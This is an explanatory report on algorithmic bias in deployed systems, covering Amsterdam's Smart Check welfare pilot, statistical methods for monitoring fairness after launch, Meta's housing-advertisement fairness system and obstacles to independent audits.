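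Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" state that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted to test it for about another year. In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was necessary. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

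### What can change between the test and the launch

The clearest cause in Amsterdam is that the people in the training data differed from those the system assessed in use. The training data came from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, and more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy". In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. The original Smart Check caught roughly half of the cases that merited investigation and wrongly flagged about 30% of the rest.

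| Per 1,000 applicants | Half merit investigation | 7% merit investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 250 | 35 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 63% | 11% |

Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for the pilot, and that the city could easily have raised it. The bias is harder to explain. The city measured it by the share of each group wrongly flagged, which equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who are blameless, so it can change when the population does. The figures for the original model imply that 53% of the Dutch and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in that data were blameless. If a corrected model wrongly flagged 14% of each group there, its false positive rates would be 26% and 35%. Among live applicants, of whom perhaps 93% in each group are blameless, the same model would wrongly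 flag 25% of Dutch and 32% of non-Dutch applicants. The gap would reopen even though the model had not changed. In the pilot, however, Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often, so there must have been another cause, possibly chance.

The link between an input and the outcome can also change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alerts after COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A similar change could affect one group more than others. If a welfare model treats several recent addresses as a warning sign of fraud, and rents then rise so fast that honest young tenants keep moving, the model will start flagging them.

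Staff can use a fair tool unfairly. Police in South Wales can photograph someone with a phone and run the face through matching software. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, states that people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers chose to scan in 2025, against about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there. That is about 65 of the 271 scans, when about 30 would be expected from the arrest figures, and the difference is far too large to be chance. As with COMPAS, arrests are an imperfect basis for comparison. A test of the software's accuracy could not have revealed this disparity, because officers chose whom to scan.

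Officers also differ in how they treat the result. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises an inspection of a different system, which compares pictures from crime scenes with custody photographs. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on a match without making enough further enquiries. The inspectors also found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. So even if officers trust every match equally, the innocent people they pursue will more often come from those groups.

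In the same custody-photograph system, the amount of bias depended on the cut-off. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the score required for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

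The National Physical Laboratory (2025) later tested the software for the government. At a lower setting, searches produced false positives for 0.04% of White people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The government and the police refused to say which setting they now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that trained staff check every match, and that it has bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. The setting matters for that claim too. London's Metropolitan Police said that an earlier test of other software had found no significant differences, but its statement, quoted by Sims, applied only to a threshold of 0.6 or above.

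A software update can also make earlier test results invalid. The custody-photograph system received a new algorithm in 2021, and government tests reported in 2022 found that it made seven times as many correct matches but produced more false positives for women than for men. The customer knew about that update, but customers using language models may not know when the model has changed, which makes any resulting harm hard to document. Refusing updates doesn't solve the problem, because the customer may miss improvements. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the vendor had improved its algorithm several times while the police kept the 2020 version.

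### How investigations create their own evidence

A system's decisions can also distort the data that its developers use to retrain it. Suppose an agency has two groups of 10,000 claimants, and 5% of each group are overpaid. The agency can check 1,000 claimants a year. Because of an old suspicion about group A, it checks 600 people in that group and 400 in group B, chosen at random within each group. It finds 30 overpayments in A and 20 in B.

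An analyst who looks only at the number of cases found will conclude that group A has 50% more fraud. If the agency divides next year's checks in proportion to those cases, it will again make 600 checks on group A and 400 on the other group, and the new results will seem to confirm the old ones. If it instead moves another 100 checks each year to the group with more recorded cases, the gap between the two groups' numbers will grow quickly.

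| Year | Checks in A and B | Overpayments found in A and B | Blameless people investigated in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 and 400 | 30 and 20 | 570 and 380 |
| 2 | 700 and 300 | 35 and 15 | 665 and 285 |
| 3 | 800 and 200 | 40 and 10 | 760 and 190 |
| 4 | 900 and 100 | 45 and 5 | 855 and 95 |

By the fourth year, the agency has recorded nine times as much fraud in group A as in group B. It also investigates nine times as many innocent people in group A, even though the true fraud rates have always been the same. In the fifth year it will stop checking group B altogether, so it will have no way to discover its mistake.

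*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) proved that, in a model of predictive policing, the software keeps sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Crimes reported by residents weaken this feedback loop but can't entirely remove it, while changing the data that go into the software can remove it.

In the example, the agency would only have to divide the number of overpayments it finds by the number of checks it makes, which gives 5% for both groups every year. This works because it chose the people to check at random. If officers in group B checked only the most suspicious claims, they would find overpayments more often, and group B would wrongly appear to have the higher rate instead. The surest remedy is to keep some random checks in every group, chosen independently of the model. Smart Check never ran long enough to learn from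 its own flags, but caseworkers' past suspicions had already determined who was in its training data.

### What does the case support?

Many people take Amsterdam as proof that careful design can't make such a system fair. Their best argument is that the city followed nearly all the standard advice and still couldn't rule out discrimination. De Zwart had warned before the pilot that balancing the data by nationality might leave migrant women, or just those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that this would be hard to notice. The widening gap for parents shows that he was right to worry. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who reviewed fairness methods for the Dutch human rights institute, makes a more general point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. She says there are countless ways to make a model select equal numbers of men and women, and most of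 them may have nothing to do with why anyone wanted equality.

But Smart Check is weak evidence that the task is impossible. The city trained it on a very unrepresentative set of people, used labels that it admitted were subjective, apparently set the cut-off too low and didn't try to correct the gap between men and women. Another team could avoid at least some of these mistakes. The case supports the narrower conclusion that tests before launch can't establish that a system will be fair in use.

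Others argue that the pilot served its purpose, because Amsterdam tried the model for a few months, saw that it couldn't vouch for it and stopped before it reached more people. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do. Other authorities have been less careful. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) reports that the city's staff mostly fail to follow up or monitor the risks of algorithms.

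This reading is largely right, but it overstates how conclusive the pilot was. With 1,600 applicants and no agreed limit on the size of a disparity, the city could not establish whether the model was biased. It ended the project partly because the alderman would have found it hard to defend. To get a clear answer, the city would have had to work out beforehand how many people it needed in each group, and have caseworkers screen the same applications. The pilot also exposed applicants to a risk that the Participation Council had asked the city not to impose on them.

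The third view is that governments shouldn't use such models on welfare applicants. People who need the money can't realistically refuse, an investigation can delay payments they live on, and by the council's figure only about 48 of the 1,600 pilot applications would have been fraudulent. A right of appeal may not win their consent. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that the prospect of a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and left their basic opposition unchanged. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. If that system made a mistake, someone would get an unnecessary letter. Weerts thinks fraud detection could be done properly in some cases, but doubts that it is worth the expense.

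Loek Berkers, one of Smart Check's data scientists, makes the strongest argument against cancelling it. He points out that cancelling the system sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asks why we hold software to a higher standard than officials. These arguments would carry more weight if the pilot had established that Smart Check clearly did better than the caseworkers, but it didn't. Still, cancelling the system did not address the caseworkers' bias. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

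## How does monitoring after deployment work?

Amsterdam ran Smart Check on live applications for a few months and then withdrew it. An organisation that keeps using a system has to keep measuring it for bias, because the software, the staff and the people it assesses can all change. Some laws now require this monitoring. The team has to decide how often to measure, how large a change to tolerate and who will act when a change exceeds that limit.

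### The monitoring cycle

Suppose an employer screens applicants with a vendor's tool. Each week, 400 people from group A and 100 from group B apply. At launch the tool selects 50% of each group. The employer and the vendor could divide the monitoring work as follows.

| Step | Vendor (developer) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records each application's inputs, score and model version | Records what the recruiter decided and whether it differed from the tool's recommendation |
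| Join | Gives every case an identifier | Adds group data and, later, outcomes such as performance reviews |
| Measure | Calculates selection rates for each customer and job over a set period | Calculates rates for the final decision as well |
| Compare | Supplies the results of its tests before launch | Chooses the baseline and the gap it will tolerate |
| Raise an alarm | Warns every customer that uses the same model | Tells the vendor |
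| Investigate | Checks the model, recent updates and the software that feeds it | Checks advertisements, the mix of applicants and recruiters' behaviour |
| Act | Corrects the model or restores an earlier version | Changes the cut-off or stops using the tool, and reviews past decisions |

The team can only analyse what the log records. If the log includes the model's version, the team can tell whether a change in the figures coincided with an update. The log should also include applications that the tool couldn't read. If the software fails on CVs with an unusual layout, those applicants get no score and are missing from any selection rate that the team calculates from scores.

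A team that compares each month only with the month before can miss a slow decline. If group B's selection rate starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a month, no single comparison looks alarming, yet after ten months the rate is 40%. Comparing each month with a fixed baseline, such as the first three months of use, would reveal the decline. For seasonal jobs, the same months of the previous year may be a better baseline.

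The vendor and the employer each have only part of the evidence. The vendor can see the scores for all its customers' applicants but not whom those customers hired, and the employer may not know that the vendor has changed the model. Their contract should therefore cover access to logs, notice of updates and a deadline for responding to an alarm.

### How settled is the practice?

Practitioners have no trusted standard for most of this, as Rao, Keller and colleagues found in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). Their report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025. (It puts total attendance at over 250, although the figures it gives for the three workshops add up to 216.) It sorts monitoring into six categories, which would raise questions like these about the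 hiring tool:

| Category | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Do the scores still predict who does the job well? |
| Operational | Do applications get lost when the software is busy? |
| Human factors | Do recruiters understand the score and notice mistakes? |
| Security | Can applicants raise their scores with hidden text? |
| Compliance | Does the employer keep the records that the law requires? |
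| Large-scale impacts | Are many employers rejecting the same people? |

Bias has no category of its own. A disparity could come under functionality, compliance or large-scale impacts, so an organisation that assigns each category to a different team could easily end up with no team responsible for bias.

Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to measure and what to do about an anomaly. They lacked good ground truth, had trouble detecting drift and found it hard to collect logs from systems spread over many computers. Companies had little incentive to report incidents or share data. Participants also disagreed about basic matters, such as who should monitor, how monitoring differs from an audit and how often to do it, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous.

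The report lists concerns, mostly about generative AI. It can't show how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it, because the researchers counted remarks and excerpts from papers, and invited the participants in the two smaller workshops. Statistics can give a fairly good answer to the question about frequency.

### The trouble with checking every week

Suppose group B's selection rate falls to 40% while group A's stays at 50%. After one week, the z-test described earlier gives

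z = 0.10 ÷ √[0.48 × 0.52 × (1/400 + 1/100)] ≈ 1.8

This z-score is below 1.96, so the gap isn't statistically significant. If the same rates continue for four weeks, z reaches 3.6 and chance becomes a very unlikely explanation. A longer window makes a real change easier to detect, but the tool keeps rejecting people in the meantime.

An impatient team might test each week's figures separately. If nothing is wrong, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so over a year the chance of at least one is

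1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Testing a running total of the data each week is better, but the chance of a false alarm over a year is still around a third. After a few false alarms, staff are likely to start ignoring alarms altogether.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the 52 tests. The weekly gap would then have to reach about 18 points to trigger an alarm. A real fall of ten points would produce a gap that large in only about 6% of weeks, so the team would wait 16 weeks on average for one.

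### A test that allows constant checking

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, adapted a better method to fairness audits. Imagine a sceptic who starts with £1 and bets that the tool favours one group. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, the sceptic chooses a stake before seeing the result. Wealth then changes according to

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(Aₜ − Bₜ)]

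W is the sceptic's wealth and t is the number of the pair. A is 1 if the tool selects the applicant from group A and 0 if it doesn't, and B is the same for group B. The stake, λ, lies between −1 and 1. A positive stake is a bet that the tool favours group A, and a negative one that it favours group B. With a stake of 0.2, the first four pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Tool selects | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
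|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | 1.2 | £1.20 |
| 2 | Both | 1 | £1.20 |
| 3 | B only | 0.8 | £0.96 |
| 4 | A only | 1.2 | £1.15 |

The team raises an alarm if wealth ever reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate it will accept. For α = 5%, the threshold is £20.

The method works because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, A − B averages zero and the sceptic's expected wealth stays at £1, whatever the stakes. Suppose the sceptic stops on reaching £20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, expected wealth would exceed 5% of £20, which is £1. That is impossible, since wealth can't fall below zero to balance the wins. The general result is Ville's inequality:

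P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The team can check the data after every applicant for years and stop whenever it likes, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

With selection rates of 50% and 40%, and independent decisions, the tool selects only the applicant from group A in 30% of pairs and only the one from group B in 20%. The best constant stake is 0.2, and the time to an alarm is then roughly

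average growth per pair = 0.3 × ln(1.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.0101

pairs needed ≈ ln(20) ÷ 0.0101 ≈ 300

At 100 pairs a week, this takes about three weeks, but it leaves three quarters of the data on group A unused. If each bet uses the average result for four applicants from group A and the result for one from group B, about 190 bets are enough, which takes just under two weeks.

A real team doesn't know the best stake in advance. Chugg and colleagues start at zero and adjust the stake after each result, which takes longer. Under their method, the expected wait is at most roughly proportional to

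(1/Δ²) × log[1/(Δ²α)]

where Δ is the true gap between the groups. Halving the gap therefore makes the wait a little more than four times as long.

Few employers would want an alarm for a gap of half a point, so the team can tolerate gaps up to a limit, ε. To do this, it plays two games at once, one to test for bias in each direction. It subtracts ε from each result and raises an alarm if wealth in either game reaches 2/α, or £40. The wait for an alarm then depends on how far the true gap exceeds the limit. With a true gap of ten points and a limit of five, the wait would be roughly four times as long as with no limit.

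Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated conventional tests on data about credit, health insurance and the US census. Without a correction for repetition, the conventional tests were sometimes faster than betting, but they raised false alarms more than half the time. With a correction, they were usually slower. Betting's guarantee against false alarms also held when the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one partway through.

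The test can miss a gap that opens and closes quickly, because wealth may never reach the threshold. An alarm doesn't show when the gap began or what caused it, and the absence of an alarm may only mean that the team has too little data. Once the vendor has fixed the tool, the team should restart the test from £1.

### Watching many groups at once

An employer with ten groups to monitor could run ten games and raise the threshold for each from £20 to £200. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) shows that combining the evidence is often better. If the tool treats many groups wrongly, multiplying the wealth from all the games raises an alarm sooner. If it fails only one group, losses in the other games can keep the product near zero, so averaging the wealth works better.

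Nobody knows beforehand how many streams of data will be faulty, so Bharti and colleagues use a combined test that takes half of the average plus half of the product. In simulations with 250 streams, the combined test detected a problem within about 50 steps when three quarters of the streams were faulty. When only a few were faulty, it was about as fast as the average, while the product alone often raised no alarm within 1,000 steps. The combined test also did well on a medical imaging model that was noticeably biased in eight of ten groups, defined by type of scan and part of the body.

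An alarm from this test means that something is wrong for some group, but the team still has to find out which one. The method also needs a result from every group at each step, so a rare group would slow it down.

Other researchers have extended the betting approach to different problems. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses it to detect changes in a language model's behavior, which would help customers whose provider updates a model without telling them. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) covers auditors who choose each new case based on earlier results. This is useful when every check costs money, as in welfare investigations.

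### Treating fairness as a limit

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, proposes treating all auditing as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". A constraint is a limit, such as a maximum difference of five percentage points between two groups' selection rates. The auditor estimates the risk that the system is exceeding the limit, and someone intervenes if that risk becomes too high.

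In the hiring example, the estimated gap after four weeks is ten points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6 to 15.4. The team can be confident that there is a gap, but not yet that it exceeds five points. After eight weeks the interval runs from 6.2 to 13.8, and the limit is clearly broken. (A team that recalculated the interval every week would need a sequential version, for the same reason as before.)

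The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiments. One method it recommends, conformal fairness, checks a model on data that must be "exchangeable" with the data used to set it up, meaning that the order of the cases makes no difference. This condition may not hold once a system has drifted. The proposal's main benefit, and also its limitation, is that it makes an organisation state in advance what risk it will accept.

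It doesn't make the limit easier to choose. In the paper's example, the COMPAS dispute, auditing software confirmed both sides' claims. The paper also counts an audit as successful if developers use the results to build a model that passes. A developer could pass by improving the audited measure while worsening others, as happened when Amsterdam corrected for nationality and made the results worse for parents.

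### Measuring drift

Selection rates show a change only after it has affected decisions, so teams also track the inputs and the scores. A common measure, the population stability index (PSI), compares the share of cases in each band now with the share at launch:

PSI = sum over bands of (share now − share at launch) × ln(share now ÷ share at launch)

Suppose the hiring tool selects everyone who scores 60 or more, and group B's scores have changed as follows.

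| Score | Group B at launch | Group B now |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 20% | 30% |
| 40 to 59 | 30% | 30% |
| 60 to 79 | 30% | 25% |
| 80 or more | 20% | 15% |

The population stability index (PSI) for group B is 0.064. By a widely used rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is a minor change and one above 0.25 is a major change, so the team would take no action. Yet the share of group B that the tool selects has fallen from 50% to 40%. If group A had the same scores as group B at launch and hasn't changed, the PSI for all applicants together is only 0.003. Teams should therefore calculate drift separately for each group and look closely at scores near the cut-off. They can't simply lower the PSI threshold, because with 100 applicants a week, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.03 on average.

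Another measure, which is easier to explain, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns. Here it is 10%, the share of the group that would have to change bands to restore the original pattern.

Neither measure shows whether a change is harmful. A change may simply mean that the employer advertised at a new college and attracted less experienced applicants. The scores can also look the same after their meaning has changed. The team can detect this only by checking whether people with the same score still do equally well in the job, which requires data on their job performance.

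### When outcomes arrive late or only for some people

An employer that reviews performance after a year won't learn until next January how this January's recruits turned out. In the meantime, it can track other signs for each group, such as who passes probation and how often recruiters overrule the tool. These are proxies, so the employer should check them against the reviews later.

Late outcomes can also mislead a team that counts them as they arrive. A hospital that tracks readmissions within 30 days should leave out anyone it discharged less than 30 days ago. Otherwise recent patients will seem healthier than earlier ones only because they have had less time to be readmitted. The safest approach is to group people by the date of the decision and compare the groups' outcomes after the same length of time.

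A harder problem arises when the decision itself determines whose outcome anyone sees. The benefits agency described earlier, for example, needs random checks to find out how many overpayments its tool misses. Suppose the tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and investigators find 300 overpayments. The agency also checks a random 5% of the 9,000 unflagged claims, which is 450, and finds nine. Each of the nine stands for 20 claims:

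missed overpayments ≈ 9 × 20 = 180

false negative rate ≈ 180 ÷ (300 + 180) = 38%

Because this estimate relies on nine cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 53%. Estimates for separate groups would be even less precise.

An employer could create a sample by interviewing 2% of rejected applicants at random, without telling the interviewers the applicants' scores. At launch that would be about five people a week. Chugg and colleagues' betting test can use samples like this one. It weights each case by how common that kind of person is in the population, divided by the chance of sampling them, but no weighting can make up for people whom nobody ever checks.

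### Responding to an alarm

The team should first look for faults in its own data. A new application form may have changed who answers the question about race, which would shift the figures even if the tool treated people the same as before. The team can then check whether the shift in the figures coincided with an update, and whether it affects every job or only one.

Restoring an earlier version is often the quickest remedy if an update caused the problem and the vendor has kept that version. A proper correction takes longer and needs its own bias test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that live systems need fixes too quickly for full retraining. Withdrawing the tool is the surest way to stop the harm it causes, but the process that replaces it may also be biased, as in Amsterdam.

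None of these remedies helps people whom the tool has already rejected. After four weeks at a 40% pass rate, it has turned down 240 of group B's 400 applicants, about 40 more than it would have at launch. Nobody can tell which 40, so recruiters would have to review all 240.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta has run one of the best-documented monitoring systems. It arose from a lawsuit, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, which the US Justice Department summarises on its website. In June 2022 the government alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated in choosing who saw housing advertisements. In a settlement, Meta paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system to reduce the disparities.

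*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta compares the people who see an advertisement with those the advertiser wanted to reach. The baseline is each group's share of all the advertisements that this target audience saw in the previous 30 days. Meta calls the gap "variance" and calculates it as in the drift example, by halving the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the advertisement's views and its baseline share. If the baseline is 50% men and 50% women, and 40% of an advertisement's views go to men, the variance is 10%.

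Ads compete in an automatic auction each time a space becomes available. When an ad is reaching too few people from a group, the system can raise the ad's bid for users who resemble that group, so that it wins more often. The software that adjusts the bids doesn't receive any individual's race or sex. Meta takes sex from users' profiles, estimates race for whole audiences with BISG, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

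The settlement sets targets for the share of housing advertisements with a gap no larger than 5% or 10%. Guidehouse, the consultancy that served as outside reviewer, reports the results for May to August 2024 in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Gap no larger than | Target, 300 or more views | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
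| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. In another four-month period, its margins on race were smaller. Guidehouse reported 81.3% against a target of 80.1%, and 58.8% against a target of 56.8%.

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match doesn't show that those totals were correct. Guidehouse also tested the method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the minimum BISG probability Meta required before assigning someone a race. It found that Meta had left some views out of the count, but too few to change the conclusion. The Justice Department says Meta had to provide any information the reviewer needed for verification. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026.

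Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta had proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, which ran no test advertisements. The researchers themselves bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements, for things such as golf, hair products and university courses, and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched on Meta's mitigation system. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system's gap was below 5%.

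This is good evidence that the system makes delivery more uniform, but weaker evidence that the audience matches the legal baseline. Outsiders can't see that baseline, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the advertisements with the system switched on, and those advertisements are bound to lie fairly close to their own average.

They also found that, with the system on, each advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the price of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of the six tests of the hair advertisement, the gap between the two groups they compared narrowed, but both groups saw the advertisement less.

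The targets allow this because they measure only the gap. They also count views instead of people. If an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal shares of the views. Each advertisement also counts equally, whether it has a thousand views or a million. Using political advertisements as a guide, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company could leave out the largest 19% of advertisements, which account for 79% of all views, and still meet the 81% target for race. They don't show that Meta did this.

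Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) set out a plan to extend the system from housing to jobs and credit, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair advertisement. The share of its audience who were Black was 60% to 65% without the system, 43% to 44% with the housing label, and 55% to 60% with a job or credit label. The system therefore seemed to have much less effect where no court had set a target, but this result comes from a single advertisement, repeated three times.

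### Live chatbot conversations

Meta can count who sees an advertisement, but the evidence of bias in a chatbot is in private conversations. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to analyse these conversations. A language model summarises each one without personal details, and software groups similar summaries together. Staff see a description of a group only if it is large enough to avoid singling anyone out.

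A company could use this method to look for bias without asking anyone's ethnicity. For example, it could compare conversations by language, which is a rough proxy for ethnicity. Suppose a chatbot refuses 2.0% of legal questions in English and 2.2% of those in Spanish. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 80,000 legal questions in each language, which a popular chatbot could receive quickly. Detecting the difference wouldn't reveal its cause, because Spanish speakers may ask about different problems. Staff could investigate further by running a paired-prompt test with translated questions.

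Clio's developers, quoted by Rao and colleagues, say the tool can't establish what a user intended or observe an answer's wider effects on society, and that findings about one chatbot may not apply to another. There is also a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off": the larger a group of conversations has to be before staff can see it, the less they learn about small minorities, as with LinkedIn's minimum group sizes. Outsiders have even less information, because providers may need users' consent to share logs and may have promised business customers not to share them.

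### Complaints and incident reports

Statistics reveal only the problems that someone thought to measure. If a video interview tool produces garbled captions, a few deaf applicants may be unable to answer the questions. They are too few to alter any selection rate, but one clear complaint could be enough to find the fault. Complaints can also come from people who never appear in the log because the application form didn't work for them.

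A single complaint seldom shows that a tool treats a whole group badly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that organisations should combine reports and look for patterns as well as settling each case. One of its examples is the American system for collecting reports of illness after vaccination, which is used to find patterns across reports. In hiring, the vendor is often best placed to do this, since 20 employers using the same tool may each receive one complaint about the same fault and dismiss it.

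Suppose the employer in the earlier example receives 30 complaints in a year, 12 of them from group B. The group makes up 20% of applicants, so if everyone were equally likely to complain, six would be expected, and the chance of 12 or more would be only about 1%. Relative to its size, group B complained 2.7 times as often as group A. That whole gap could be due to a greater willingness to complain about the same treatment. But if group B's members were more reluctant to complain, perhaps because they feared the consequences, the true difference in treatment would be larger than the gap in complaints.

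*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Bharti et al., 2025) describes a sequential test that uses individual reports to check in real time whether a demographic group is being harmed. The results depend on who sends in reports. Participants in the NIST workshops said that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. They also said that news coverage strongly affects which incidents people record, and some participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour. An employer can help by putting a short complaint form in every rejection letter and recording the job, date and model version with each reply.

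## What stands in the way of open and independent audits?

An employer can see every rejection and complaint, but an outsider usually has to ask for that evidence, and the employer can refuse. If it agrees, it may still decide what the auditor sees, how much to pay the auditor and what to make public.

### What each kind of access can show

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) distinguishes black-box access from white-box access, in which the auditor has the model itself. Companies can also share source code or records of past decisions, and each kind of access lets auditors draw different conclusions.

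| The auditor has | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Whether changing only a name changes the answer; error rates on the auditor's own test cases | Selection rates among real applicants; the cause of a gap; whether other users get the same answers |
| Records of real decisions | Selection rates for each job, if the records include group membership | Why the rates differ; whether a fairer model would work as well |
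| Source code and training data | Whether race is an input; whether the developer's bias checks work as described | What happened to applicants after launch |
| The model itself | Which inputs drive a score; how any test case would score, without the company watching | How employers use the scores; whether this is the version in use |

Auditors with more technical access still need the other kinds of access. An auditor who reads the code might discover that a hiring tool drops applicants with incomplete tests, but would need the decision records to find out how many of those applicants were disabled.

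Black-box access is better for proving a fault than for ruling one out. If a product repeatedly gives worse answers for Black-sounding names, the company can't dismiss the result on the grounds that the auditor never saw the code. But if the auditor finds no gap, one may still exist in cases the auditor didn't test.

### Trade secrets, terms of service and privacy

Companies keep models secret so that competitors can't copy them. Even black-box testing carries some risk, since someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation. Ajarra and Basu propose giving the auditor less information per query. The auditor submits one applicant from each of two groups, and the company returns only the difference between the two decisions: +1 if the tool selects only the first applicant, −1 if it selects only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. As in the betting test described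 earlier, the average of these differences over many random pairs equals the gap in selection rates.

Choosing a small set of such queries to identify the model is provably NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The protection is only partial, because when a tool gives yes-or-no decisions, an answer of +1 or −1 reveals both decisions and only a 0 hides anything.

A simpler remedy is to let the auditor examine the secret material on the company's premises or computers. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited pymetrics this way, inside a virtual machine that the company provided (*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, 2021). Their non-disclosure terms covered only source code, data and internal manuals.

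Terms of service hinder auditors who work without a company's permission. Many websites forbid fake accounts and scraping, the automatic collection of pages, but outsiders often need both when a company won't share data. In August 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements and misinformation on Facebook. The AI Now Institute, which cites the case, wrote in 2023 that American courts had not settled whether scraping for research broke the federal anti-hacking law. The institute supports a "safe harbour" that would protect researchers acting in good faith from charges under that law. This protection alone wouldn't stop a company from closing their accounts.

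Meta defended its decision on grounds of privacy. The records that reveal bias do contain sensitive facts about people who never agreed to an audit, though companies can also use privacy as an excuse. To protect these people, the data's owner can run the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for journalists, or remove names and restrict access. Bommasani and colleagues print in full the agreement behind the 2026 study of pymetrics, which required the researchers to encrypt the data, delete them within 24 hours of the agreement's end, and log everyone who used them. The researchers' access ended on 31 December 2025, about six months before they presented the paper, so they can't rerun the analysis for a reader who doubts a figure.

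Lawmakers can also require companies to grant access. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, and Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider a similar rule for hiring vendors. They doubt that many vendors will grant access voluntarily, particularly after seeing the study's findings. The AI Now Institute points out that companies can still obstruct access under such laws, for example by calling a request too burdensome. The EU law also requires researchers to belong to an academic institution, which may exclude journalists and campaign groups.

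### Payment and control over publication

An auditor paid by the companies it audits has a reason to set an easy test. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its product, so an auditor who adopts stricter rules than the law requires may lose business. The researchers know this market well because they all work for BABL AI, a company that sells audits.

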